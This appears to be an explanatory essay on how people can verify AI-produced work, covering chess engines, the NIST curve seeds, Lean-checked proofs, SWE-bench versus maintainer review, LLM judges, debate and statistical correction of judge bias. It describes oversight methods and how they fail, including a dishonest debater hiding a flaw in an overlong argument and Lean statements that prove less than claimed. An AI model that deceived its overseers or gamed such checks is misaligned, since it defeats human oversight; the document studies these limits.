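People have the same problem with one another, and they deal with it partly by looking at how the work was produced. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and he calls looking at the work itself output-focused evaluation. Someone who can't follow the equations in a string theory textbook can still find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Researchers who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get about an AI system, so people have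 to rely more on checking its output.

Some outputs can withstand that kind of scrutiny no matter who produced them. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. The evidence then comes from the world, in the sense of the second premise, and doesn't depend on the honesty of the system that did the work. How much this evidence settles varies considerably from case to case.

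### How chess engines earned their authority

Chess players accept computer verdicts that they could not have reached themselves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and commentators now routinely use chess programs, or engines, to judge whether a grandmaster's move was a mistake. Grandmasters did not have to approve the engines' verdicts first, because the engines won games and, as Leike says of chess, you don't have to understand the strategy to see who won.

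Rating systems turn those wins into a measure of strength. In the Elo system, the standard one in chess, player A's expected score against player B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the players' ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game. If the actual score is higher, the player's rating goes up. Only results enter the formula, so engines far stronger than any person can rate one another by playing, and nobody has to judge the quality of their moves.

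The evidence for trusting engines on individual moves is less direct. Huyen observes that the outcome of a chess game is easier to evaluate than the strength of a single move. An engine picks its moves by evaluating the positions they lead to, so one that often evaluated positions badly would lose to one that evaluated them well. Winning is therefore good evidence that an engine's evaluations are right on the whole, though any particular one may be wrong. In positions with seven pieces or fewer, players can check an evaluation directly, because programmers have worked backward from the end of the game and stored the correct result of each position in tables.

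People still decide what a chess engine's evaluations should be used for. The engine looks for the move most likely to win against strong play, but that move may depend on a follow-up twenty moves deep that a beginner would never find. A coach may well prefer a simpler move, and matches between engines can't determine which of the two a beginner should learn.

Chess is also unusually easy to evaluate because everyone agrees on the rules, games end quickly, and engines can play millions of them without harm. The company with the car-repair chatbot has some of these advantages, since it can check whether a car starts. But it may have to wait five years to learn whether a repair lasts that long, and it can't let customers test dangerous advice about brakes.

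### The elliptic-curve seeds

An answer can also be hard to find and easy to confirm. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted ECDSA, a digital signature method that lets people prove a message came from them. ECDSA does arithmetic on elliptic curves, and the standard lists particular curves to use. For many of these, a scrambling function applied to a published number, called a seed, determines one of the numbers in the curve's equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew how to exploit.

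According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation of the seeds' origin until October 2026 was the recollection of an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, that they came from a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators looked for the phrase, and there was a bounty for finding the seeds' origin. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then found that the seeds were the output of lrand48, an ordinary random-number generator, started from the reading of a computer's clock (Owen, *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, 2026).

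Anyone can confirm this by starting the same generator from the same clock reading and comparing the output with the published seed. A match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. The seed for P-256, one of the curves, is 160 bits long, and a decade has about 2²⁸ seconds, so someone who tried every second would have about a 1 in 2¹³² chance of hitting the seed by luck. Trying thousands of ways to arrange the generator's output would still leave a coincidence extremely unlikely. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered the bounty, reproduced the result and announced it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

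The numbers would still match even if Claude were dishonest or wrong about everything else, so nobody had to decide whether it was a good judge of cryptographic history. The joke phrase, by contrast, depended on one person's memory.

The match shows where the seeds came from, but people still have to weigh the evidence to decide whether the curves are safe. Anthropic concludes that a backdoor is now much less plausible and that nobody needs to change anything. Owen lists a few things that remain unexplained, including one seed for another family of curves and why the NSA passed over some usable candidates. A determined skeptic could still ask about those, since a backdoor would have required somebody to choose one seed over another.

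### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics seems to offer the cleanest way to avoid this circularity. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check each step. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive it looks.

Experts still have to check ordinary written proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions written by experts. *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, from dig.watch, reports that after feedback from specialists, the company said at least five attempts were probably correct. It had been confident in another attempt that turned out to be wrong, and specialists were still reading several more.

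The October release was far too large for that treatment. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. Around 45% came with Lean code. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

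Lean may have kept such errors out of the other papers, but these withdrawals are weak evidence that it did. All three go back to a single mistake, and more than half of the papers had no code, so a mistake in a random paper would more likely than not have been in one of those anyway. A better reason to trust Lean is that a proof that depended on a wrong sign should fail its check.

But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so someone has to confirm that this statement is the paper's theorem. Xena illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

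That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, a file might state a theorem only for numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof, but the result would be worthless.

Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release and finds that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had described the files only as Lean code that went with the papers, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

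The same difference came up again in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that any four-dimensional space with the shape of a sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, so a single exception would refute it. According to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers also make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many exceptions. Mathematicians can't rely on the check of the single example for those claims.

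Even confirming what a statement means can be a large job. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the relevant definitions were in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it uses the proof to check the statement, when people were supposed to rely on the statement to know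 what had been proved.

Machine checking also has practical obstacles. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that can let it accept a false proof. These problems don't make machine checking less reliable than human reading, but a claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" is only as reliable as the work somebody has done to confirm what was checked and how.

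People also decide which definitions other mathematicians will build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems and support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean. But they object to calls to do it as quickly as possible, and warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but a mathematician may still find the proof's definitions useless for the next theorem.

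### Software that passes its tests

Programmers have long checked code by running it. Huyen gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Given 15 and 20, it should return 5. If it returns anything else, it is wrong, and no rater has to read the code. A set of such tests can grade any number of models in minutes. But a function that always returned 5 would also pass that one test, so the result depends on how well somebody chose the tests.

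SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, applies this method to real software. It gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project and runs tests on the model's solution. The tests come from the change human developers made to fix the problem. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, consider much more than whether the tests pass.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and its solutions passed all the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 solutions by hand and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what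 the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time people had originally taken to do the tasks.

The reviewers in that study worked for METR and knew they were looking at a model's work. A larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed both weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 AI-generated solutions to 95 problems, without telling them who or what had written each one. It also mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier.

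The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human solutions. METR therefore treated 68% as the full mark, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its solutions. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Models scored about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests, and about 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the solution broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

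The size of the gap is hard to generalize. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better. Still, the study is good evidence that passing the tests was not the same as being acceptable to a project, and that people were needed to find this out.

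Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other solutions that work equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI adds that such flaws are becoming easier to detect as models improve. A strong model can help people find a bad test, but someone still has to decide what the test should have required.

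METR suggests that maintainers' standards may also change as AI systems write and review more of the code. Much of what maintainers asked for, such as readable code and good documentation, is there because other people will have to work on the project later. If maintainers decide that only AI systems will ever edit a file, they might accept the same code that they would reject today.

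## Can a judge grade work it could not have done itself?

Most chatbot answers can't be verified by checking a proof or running a test, so a judge has to read them and decide how good they are. Leike's principle that checking is easier than doing suggests that a judge could grade even answers it couldn't have written. For example, a model might recognize a correct tax calculation that it would have got wrong itself. If so, the best model available could grade models as capable as itself, even on questions that all of them find hard. Those questions matter most when a new model comes out, because developers learn very little from a test that every model passes.

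In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on finance questions. Their judges graded answers fairly well on questions they could answer themselves and badly on the rest, unless they had a correct answer to compare against.

### Finance questions with and without an answer key

Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 short conversations of two questions each, with a worked answer to every question. Each question and answer took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. In one conversation, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the model must say what to record in the accounts for December 31. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so nine months cost $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000, so it must record another $4,875 as owed. A wrong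 answer that reported only the $3,000 could sound as confident as the correct one.

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", with instructions to mark it incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the three reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure.

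Five of the six models then graded the remaining responses. Each graded them with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures come from the paper's April 2026 revision, which still uses the same five judges.

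| Judge | All questions: no key | Own key | Human key | Questions the judge got wrong: no key | Own key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

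Grading without a key, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14, on the questions it had got wrong itself, which is barely better than chance. Its overall kappa was 0.47, which is moderate agreement and might be enough for a company. The overall kappa was higher because GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the questions correctly, and most of the responses it graded were to those questions. On a benchmark hard enough to challenge the best models, the judge could easily get most of the questions wrong.

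Writing its own answer key first didn't help GPT-4o grade the questions it had got wrong. A judge that compares responses with its own wrong answer will tend to approve the same mistake and reject the right answer. With the human key, GPT-4o's kappa on these questions rose to 0.81. On questions it had answered correctly, its kappa with a human key was only 0.59, but the samples are small and the difference may not mean much.

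The table also shows that, on the finance questions, giving the judge a correct answer helped more than using a stronger model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered only 46% of the questions correctly, reached 0.63 with a human key. GPT-4o reached 0.47 without a key and 0.52 with its own.

Judges did better when they had to pick the correct response from a pair, but they still had more trouble with questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Without an answer key, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. Phi 4's kappa was −0.08 on the questions it had failed, slightly worse than guessing.

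The human key's advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the human graders had the same keys and were told to treat them as correct even if they noticed an error. Giving a judge that key therefore brings it closer to the human verdicts whether or not the key is correct. The analysts had verified the finance keys, so this effect should be small, but a study in which experts graded without a key would be more convincing.

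### What newer judges have changed

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and current judges are far better at recognizing correct answers. JudgeBench (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on 350 of these pairs. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 66.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.4, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

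These differences are much larger than the ones on MT-Bench, where the same 21 judges all agreed with people to a similar degree. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge can apparently agree with people about which chat answer is better and still often fail to identify which of two answers is wrong.

However, a score of 96% doesn't show that a judge can grade work it couldn't have done, because Gemini 3.1 Pro can also solve many more problems than GPT-4o could. A judge could score well on JudgeBench by solving each problem and picking the response that matched its answer, even if checking an answer were no easier than producing one. To rule this out, researchers would have to report a judge's score on the problems it can't solve, as Krumdick and colleagues did. JudgeBench may contain too few problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro can't solve for this test to work.

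Recent judges still do much worse on some material than their averages suggest. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 classified 97.1% of answers correctly, but only 63.1% on the part of the benchmark that judges found hardest. The study's older open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, scored 83.0% on that part. It also scored 85.4% on JudgeBench, higher than GPT-5.4. A company that picks its judge by release date or general reputation may end up with a worse one.

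In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that judges disagree about correctness much more than about harmfulness. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time, and on which was more factually accurate only 64.2%. Chance agreement would be 50%. A reader can often tell that an answer is harmful from its wording, but has to know something about the subject to tell that it is false.

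### Judges without a key are too generous

Judges without a reference answer tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) first tested what judges knew about a task, then had them grade answers with and without a reference, and found this pattern across three languages. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human grades where those were available.

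Judge models are also lenient when they score responses on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale and varied from one run to the next. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when a judge reads each one on its own.

This leniency can hide much of the difference between weak and strong models. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers but also half of the wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 90.5%, close to its true accuracy, but a model that is right only 60% of the time would score 77%. The 30-point gap between them would shrink to 13.5 points, and a developer who had tested the judge only on the better model would not have noticed the problem.

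Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample of answers with references before using it without them. This test would reveal the problem in the example if the sample contained enough wrong answers and its questions were as hard as those the judge would later be used on.

### A bad key can be worse than none

Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 answer keys that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of zero and wrote that the three points lie on a line. A judge using this key would have marked every correct answer wrong.

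To measure the harm, the researchers had people rewrite good keys to keep their style but lead to a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa across the judges was 0.69 with the original keys, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with the altered ones. A key taken from a different question did no harm (kappa was 0.50), presumably because the judges could recognize an irrelevant key more easily than one with a plausible mistake.

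GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong answer key. In one case, someone had swapped the key's definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o identified the discrepancy and accepted a response that defined them correctly. This is good judgment when the key is wrong, but a judge that can overrule a key might also overrule a correct one when its own answer is wrong. The developer would then lose the key's benefit on the questions the judge would get wrong without it.

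People don't always have to write the keys themselves. Krumdick and colleagues also tested keys that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed were correct. These gave a kappa of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written keys, and they conclude that verifying a model's answers can be enough. But this comparison covered only questions that GPT-4o could answer. If no model can produce a correct answer, an expert has to write the key.

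Answer keys written by people need checking too. In one of the paper's examples, a finance question gives a property value of $550,750,000, while the experts' worked answer uses $550,744,248.99. The difference doesn't affect the final percentage, but it would matter if a judge required every number in a response to match the key.

Even a correct reference answer can mislead a judge when other answers are also good. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges using balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on right and wrong answers. On 500 pairs, a judge reached 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. The last score is high partly because a correct answer often just repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognize. In the same study, judges checking 310 summaries for errors flagged more error-free sentences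 when they were given a reference. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, but it makes sense because two good summaries of the same article can mention different facts.

Grading short factual answers can have the same problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges that rely only on reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they all use the same incomplete references.

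### Debate as help for a weaker judge

A judge without an answer key might still reach the right verdict if somebody pointed out what to look for. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed providing this help through debate. Two strong models argue for different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The judge only needs to follow the dispute, not find the answer itself. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie when both sides are equally capable.

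The first experiments with people were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested short debates about long stories from the QuALITY benchmark. Some people wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and others acted as judges, choosing between the answers without time to read the whole story. Seeing the arguments did not make the judges more accurate, even when each side could reply to the other.

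Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, human debaters who had read a story argued before human judges who had not. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after "consultancy", in which they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. Consultancy is a useful comparison because it closely resembles asking one AI system for advice.

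Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judges saw only the debate. A program marked which quotations were genuine.

| Judge | Without help | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

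Khan and colleagues also selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. This made the judges more accurate, although it could have made them easier to fool. Accuracy may have improved because the debater with the right answer could find better quotations, which made it easier to argue persuasively.

In all of these studies, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. With an hour to read the story, most judges could have answered the question themselves. A judge that has read everything but can't follow the mathematics has a harder task, which is closer to grading a more capable model.

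*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covered both situations. Weaker models judged debates between stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding and logic, among other tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate seems to be good at giving a judge missing facts, but much less reliable when the judge lacks the ability to do the task.

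In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, who were developing debate at OpenAI, had already described a way it could fail on hard problems. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. The judge then has no reason to prefer the honest side. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to prevent this, in which one model breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They proved that honesty is rewarded in this game under certain assumptions, but the proof doesn't show that the method works with real models and judges.

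Results from 2025 are also divided. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 up to ten percentage points more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. The studies by Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the oversight methods they tested. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues considered chains in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, they calculated a 51.7% chance of success in a debate game, and around 10% in games that involved finding hidden flaws in code or detecting bad advice in a war game. Debate did much better than the other methods, but it would still fail about half the time, which is too often for a safety check.

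### Dividing the work between people and models

Another option is to let a judge grade what it can and send people the rest. This works if the judge's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Suppose a judge is confident about 70% of answers and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the others. Alone, it is right 84.5% of the time. If people who are right 80% of the time grade the others, the combined accuracy is 90.5%, higher than either alone. The advantage disappears if people also find those answers harder, or if the judge is confidently wrong.

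Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined human and AI ratings for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Combining them according to the AI judge's confidence worked better than using either set alone. Giving the human raters an AI assistant also made them more accurate. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but used it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence.

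This overreliance is likely in the common arrangement where a model grades everything and people review its verdicts and correct any mistakes. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that this turns into rubber-stamping. It describes an alternative in which people set the standard from the start by deciding which pieces of information a good answer should contain. Software then searches new responses for the pieces people have already identified, so they spend less time rereading similar text.

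People can also decide how much different qualities should matter. Cao and colleagues had judges compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All of them found the same plan more specific, but they disagreed about how much that should count. The researchers then learned new weights for the qualities from reference labels, which came from people, models or benchmark keys. Average agreement with labels not used to learn the weights rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting corrects a judge that gives qualities the wrong weights, but it can't do much for one that can't tell which answer is right, because giving more weight to "correctness" then only gives more weight to a bad guess.

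### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy when specialists can only reject wrong options. For example, if a patient's symptoms suggest four possible diagnoses from four branches of medicine, a heart specialist may be able to rule out only the heart condition.

If the model chose the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out, it was wrong. If it chose another one, it may have been right or wrong. Assume that the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. With *K* options, there are *K* − 1 wrong ones, so a wrong answer will match the rejected option once in every *K* − 1 cases on average. The model's accuracy is therefore

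*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

where *q* is the share of questions on which the model chose the rejected option. If that happens on 5% of questions with four options, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Nobody had to know the correct answer to any question.

The method needs more labels in return. Under the same assumption, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* rejections to match the precision of one full answer. With a model that is right 85% of the time, that is about 3.4 rejections for four options and about 10.4 for ten. The method can still be worthwhile if rejections are quick and full answers would take a committee of specialists.

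The assumption about which options get rejected is more worrying. If specialists mostly rule out absurd options that no model would choose, *q* will be close to zero and a poor model will look excellent. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each specialist an option at random, but then some specialists will get the correct option or one they know nothing about. The method works best for questions whose wrong options are all plausible and fall clearly within some specialist's field.

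### Where checking is easier, and by how much

Checking an answer is much quicker than producing one, provided the checker has a correct answer to compare it with. The public file of human verdicts from *No Free Labels* includes a time for each verdict. The median of the first 47 is 276, presumably seconds, which is about four and a half minutes. The analysts needed about an hour to write each question and its correct answer, roughly 13 times as long. The comparison is rough because that hour included inventing the question, but it explains why writing a correct answer once and reusing it for many models is an attractive use of experts' time.

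Without an answer key, the judges in that study were only slightly better at checking answers than at producing them. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 on response pairs from questions it had failed corresponds to picking the correct response about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is not accurate enough to make individual verdicts useful. Newer models may have a larger advantage, but measuring it would require questions hard enough for them to fail.

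Help makes much more difference when the judge's problem is missing information. The debates about stories raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both models and people, because a genuine quotation can settle what happened in a story. Similarly, a bug report can settle whether a program has a bug by including an input that crashes it. No such evidence exists for many judgments in finance, medicine or law, where the person checking needs most of the knowledge required to do the work.

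People have this difficulty too. In the same public file, three analysts read GPT-4o's explanation of how to compute the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio, which is done with a standard textbook formula. They had the key, but one marked the response incorrect and the other two weren't sure.

A model judge may have even less of an advantage in legal writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90. When another language model graded the exam answers, its grades differed substantially from the examining committee's.

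## How many human labels can a judge save, and must they be renewed?

A judge that makes mistakes can still save human work if people measure those mistakes on a sample. A company might have a judge grade 100,000 of its chatbot's answers, pay experts to grade another 1,000, and use the experts' verdicts, or labels, to correct the judge's average. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that this saves the company at most half the labels it would otherwise need when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the chatbot is right. A better judge can save more, but the company still needs some labels, and usually needs new ones for each new model.

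### How a judge's mistakes become bias

In the simplest case, every answer is either right or wrong. Its true score *s* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the judge's score *s̃* is 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if the judge fails it. Let *b* be the share of the candidate's answers that are right, *p* the share of right answers that the judge passes, and *q* the share of wrong answers that it fails. Then

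agreement rate = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*

judge bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

The judge's bias is the share of answers it wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. A judge can therefore make many mistakes and still have no bias, as long as the two shares are equal.

The bias also depends on the candidate's true score, even if *p* and *q* never change, as with the lenient judge described earlier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge overrates every candidate whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above it.

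This judge narrows the gaps between candidates but still puts them in the right order. The order can change when the judge is more lenient with one candidate than with another.

### Why a high agreement rate can't guarantee a ranking

If the agreement rate is *r*, the judge is wrong about a share 1 − *r* of the answers. In the worst case, all those mistakes go in the same direction, so the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* either way. Two candidates can have opposite biases. The agreement rate therefore guarantees their order only if their true scores differ by more than

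2(1 − *r*)

At an agreement rate of 85%, which GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench, the judge's mistakes can change the gap between two candidates' scores by up to 30 percentage points. Suppose one candidate is right 60% of the time and another 80%. If all the judge's mistakes on the first raised its score and all its mistakes on the second lowered its score, they would score 75% and 65%. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, the judge would need an agreement rate above 99% for both.

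A judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order when they are better than it is. Suppose a test has 100 yes-no questions, and the judge marks candidates by comparing their answers with its own, 70 of which are right. Candidate A gets those 70 right and 10 more, while candidate B gets them right and 20 more. Each additional right answer contradicts the judge and loses a point, so A scores 90, B scores 80, and a perfect candidate would score 70. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens on yes-no questions whenever the candidates correctly answer every question the judge does. Real mistakes rarely all go in one direction, so most rankings are safer than this one.

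Better models usually get a few questions wrong that weaker ones get right, which makes a complete reversal less likely. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU's questions correctly, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard from July 2024. Its ranking differed considerably from the true one but did not fully reverse it. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong option at random, preserved the ranking almost perfectly. Its random mistakes hurt all the candidates about equally, whereas a real judge gives extra credit to candidates that make the same mistakes it does.

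### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labels to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. In its basic form, the estimate of the candidate's true score is

(average of *s̃* on the unlabeled answers) + (average of *s* − *s̃* on the labeled answers)

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 100,000 answers. Experts grade another 500 answers and pass 79% of them, while the judge passes 84% of the same 500. The judge's pass rate was five points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 5, or 77%. If the 500 answers are a random sample, this estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is.

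A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. With *n* labels, the experts' average alone has a variance of Var(*s*)/*n*. With a very large number of judge verdicts, the corrected estimate has a variance of about Var(*s* − *s̃*)/*n*, which is larger if the judge and the experts disagree often. The usual solution is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ. Setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic version above. The best weight is close to Cov(*s*, *s̃*)/Var(*s̃*). In theory, the estimate with the best weight is never less precise than the experts' average alone.

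The remaining variance depends on ρ, the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores. Dorner and colleagues define the sample efficiency factor as the variance without the judge divided by the variance with it, and show that it can't exceed

1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 1,000 labels are as informative as 2,000 would be without a judge. The factor gets close to this limit when judge verdicts far outnumber labels. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method can do better if it uses only the two sets of scores.

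Consider two judges grading a candidate that is right 80% of the time:

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 87.5% | 95% |
| Wrong answers failed | 50% | 95% |
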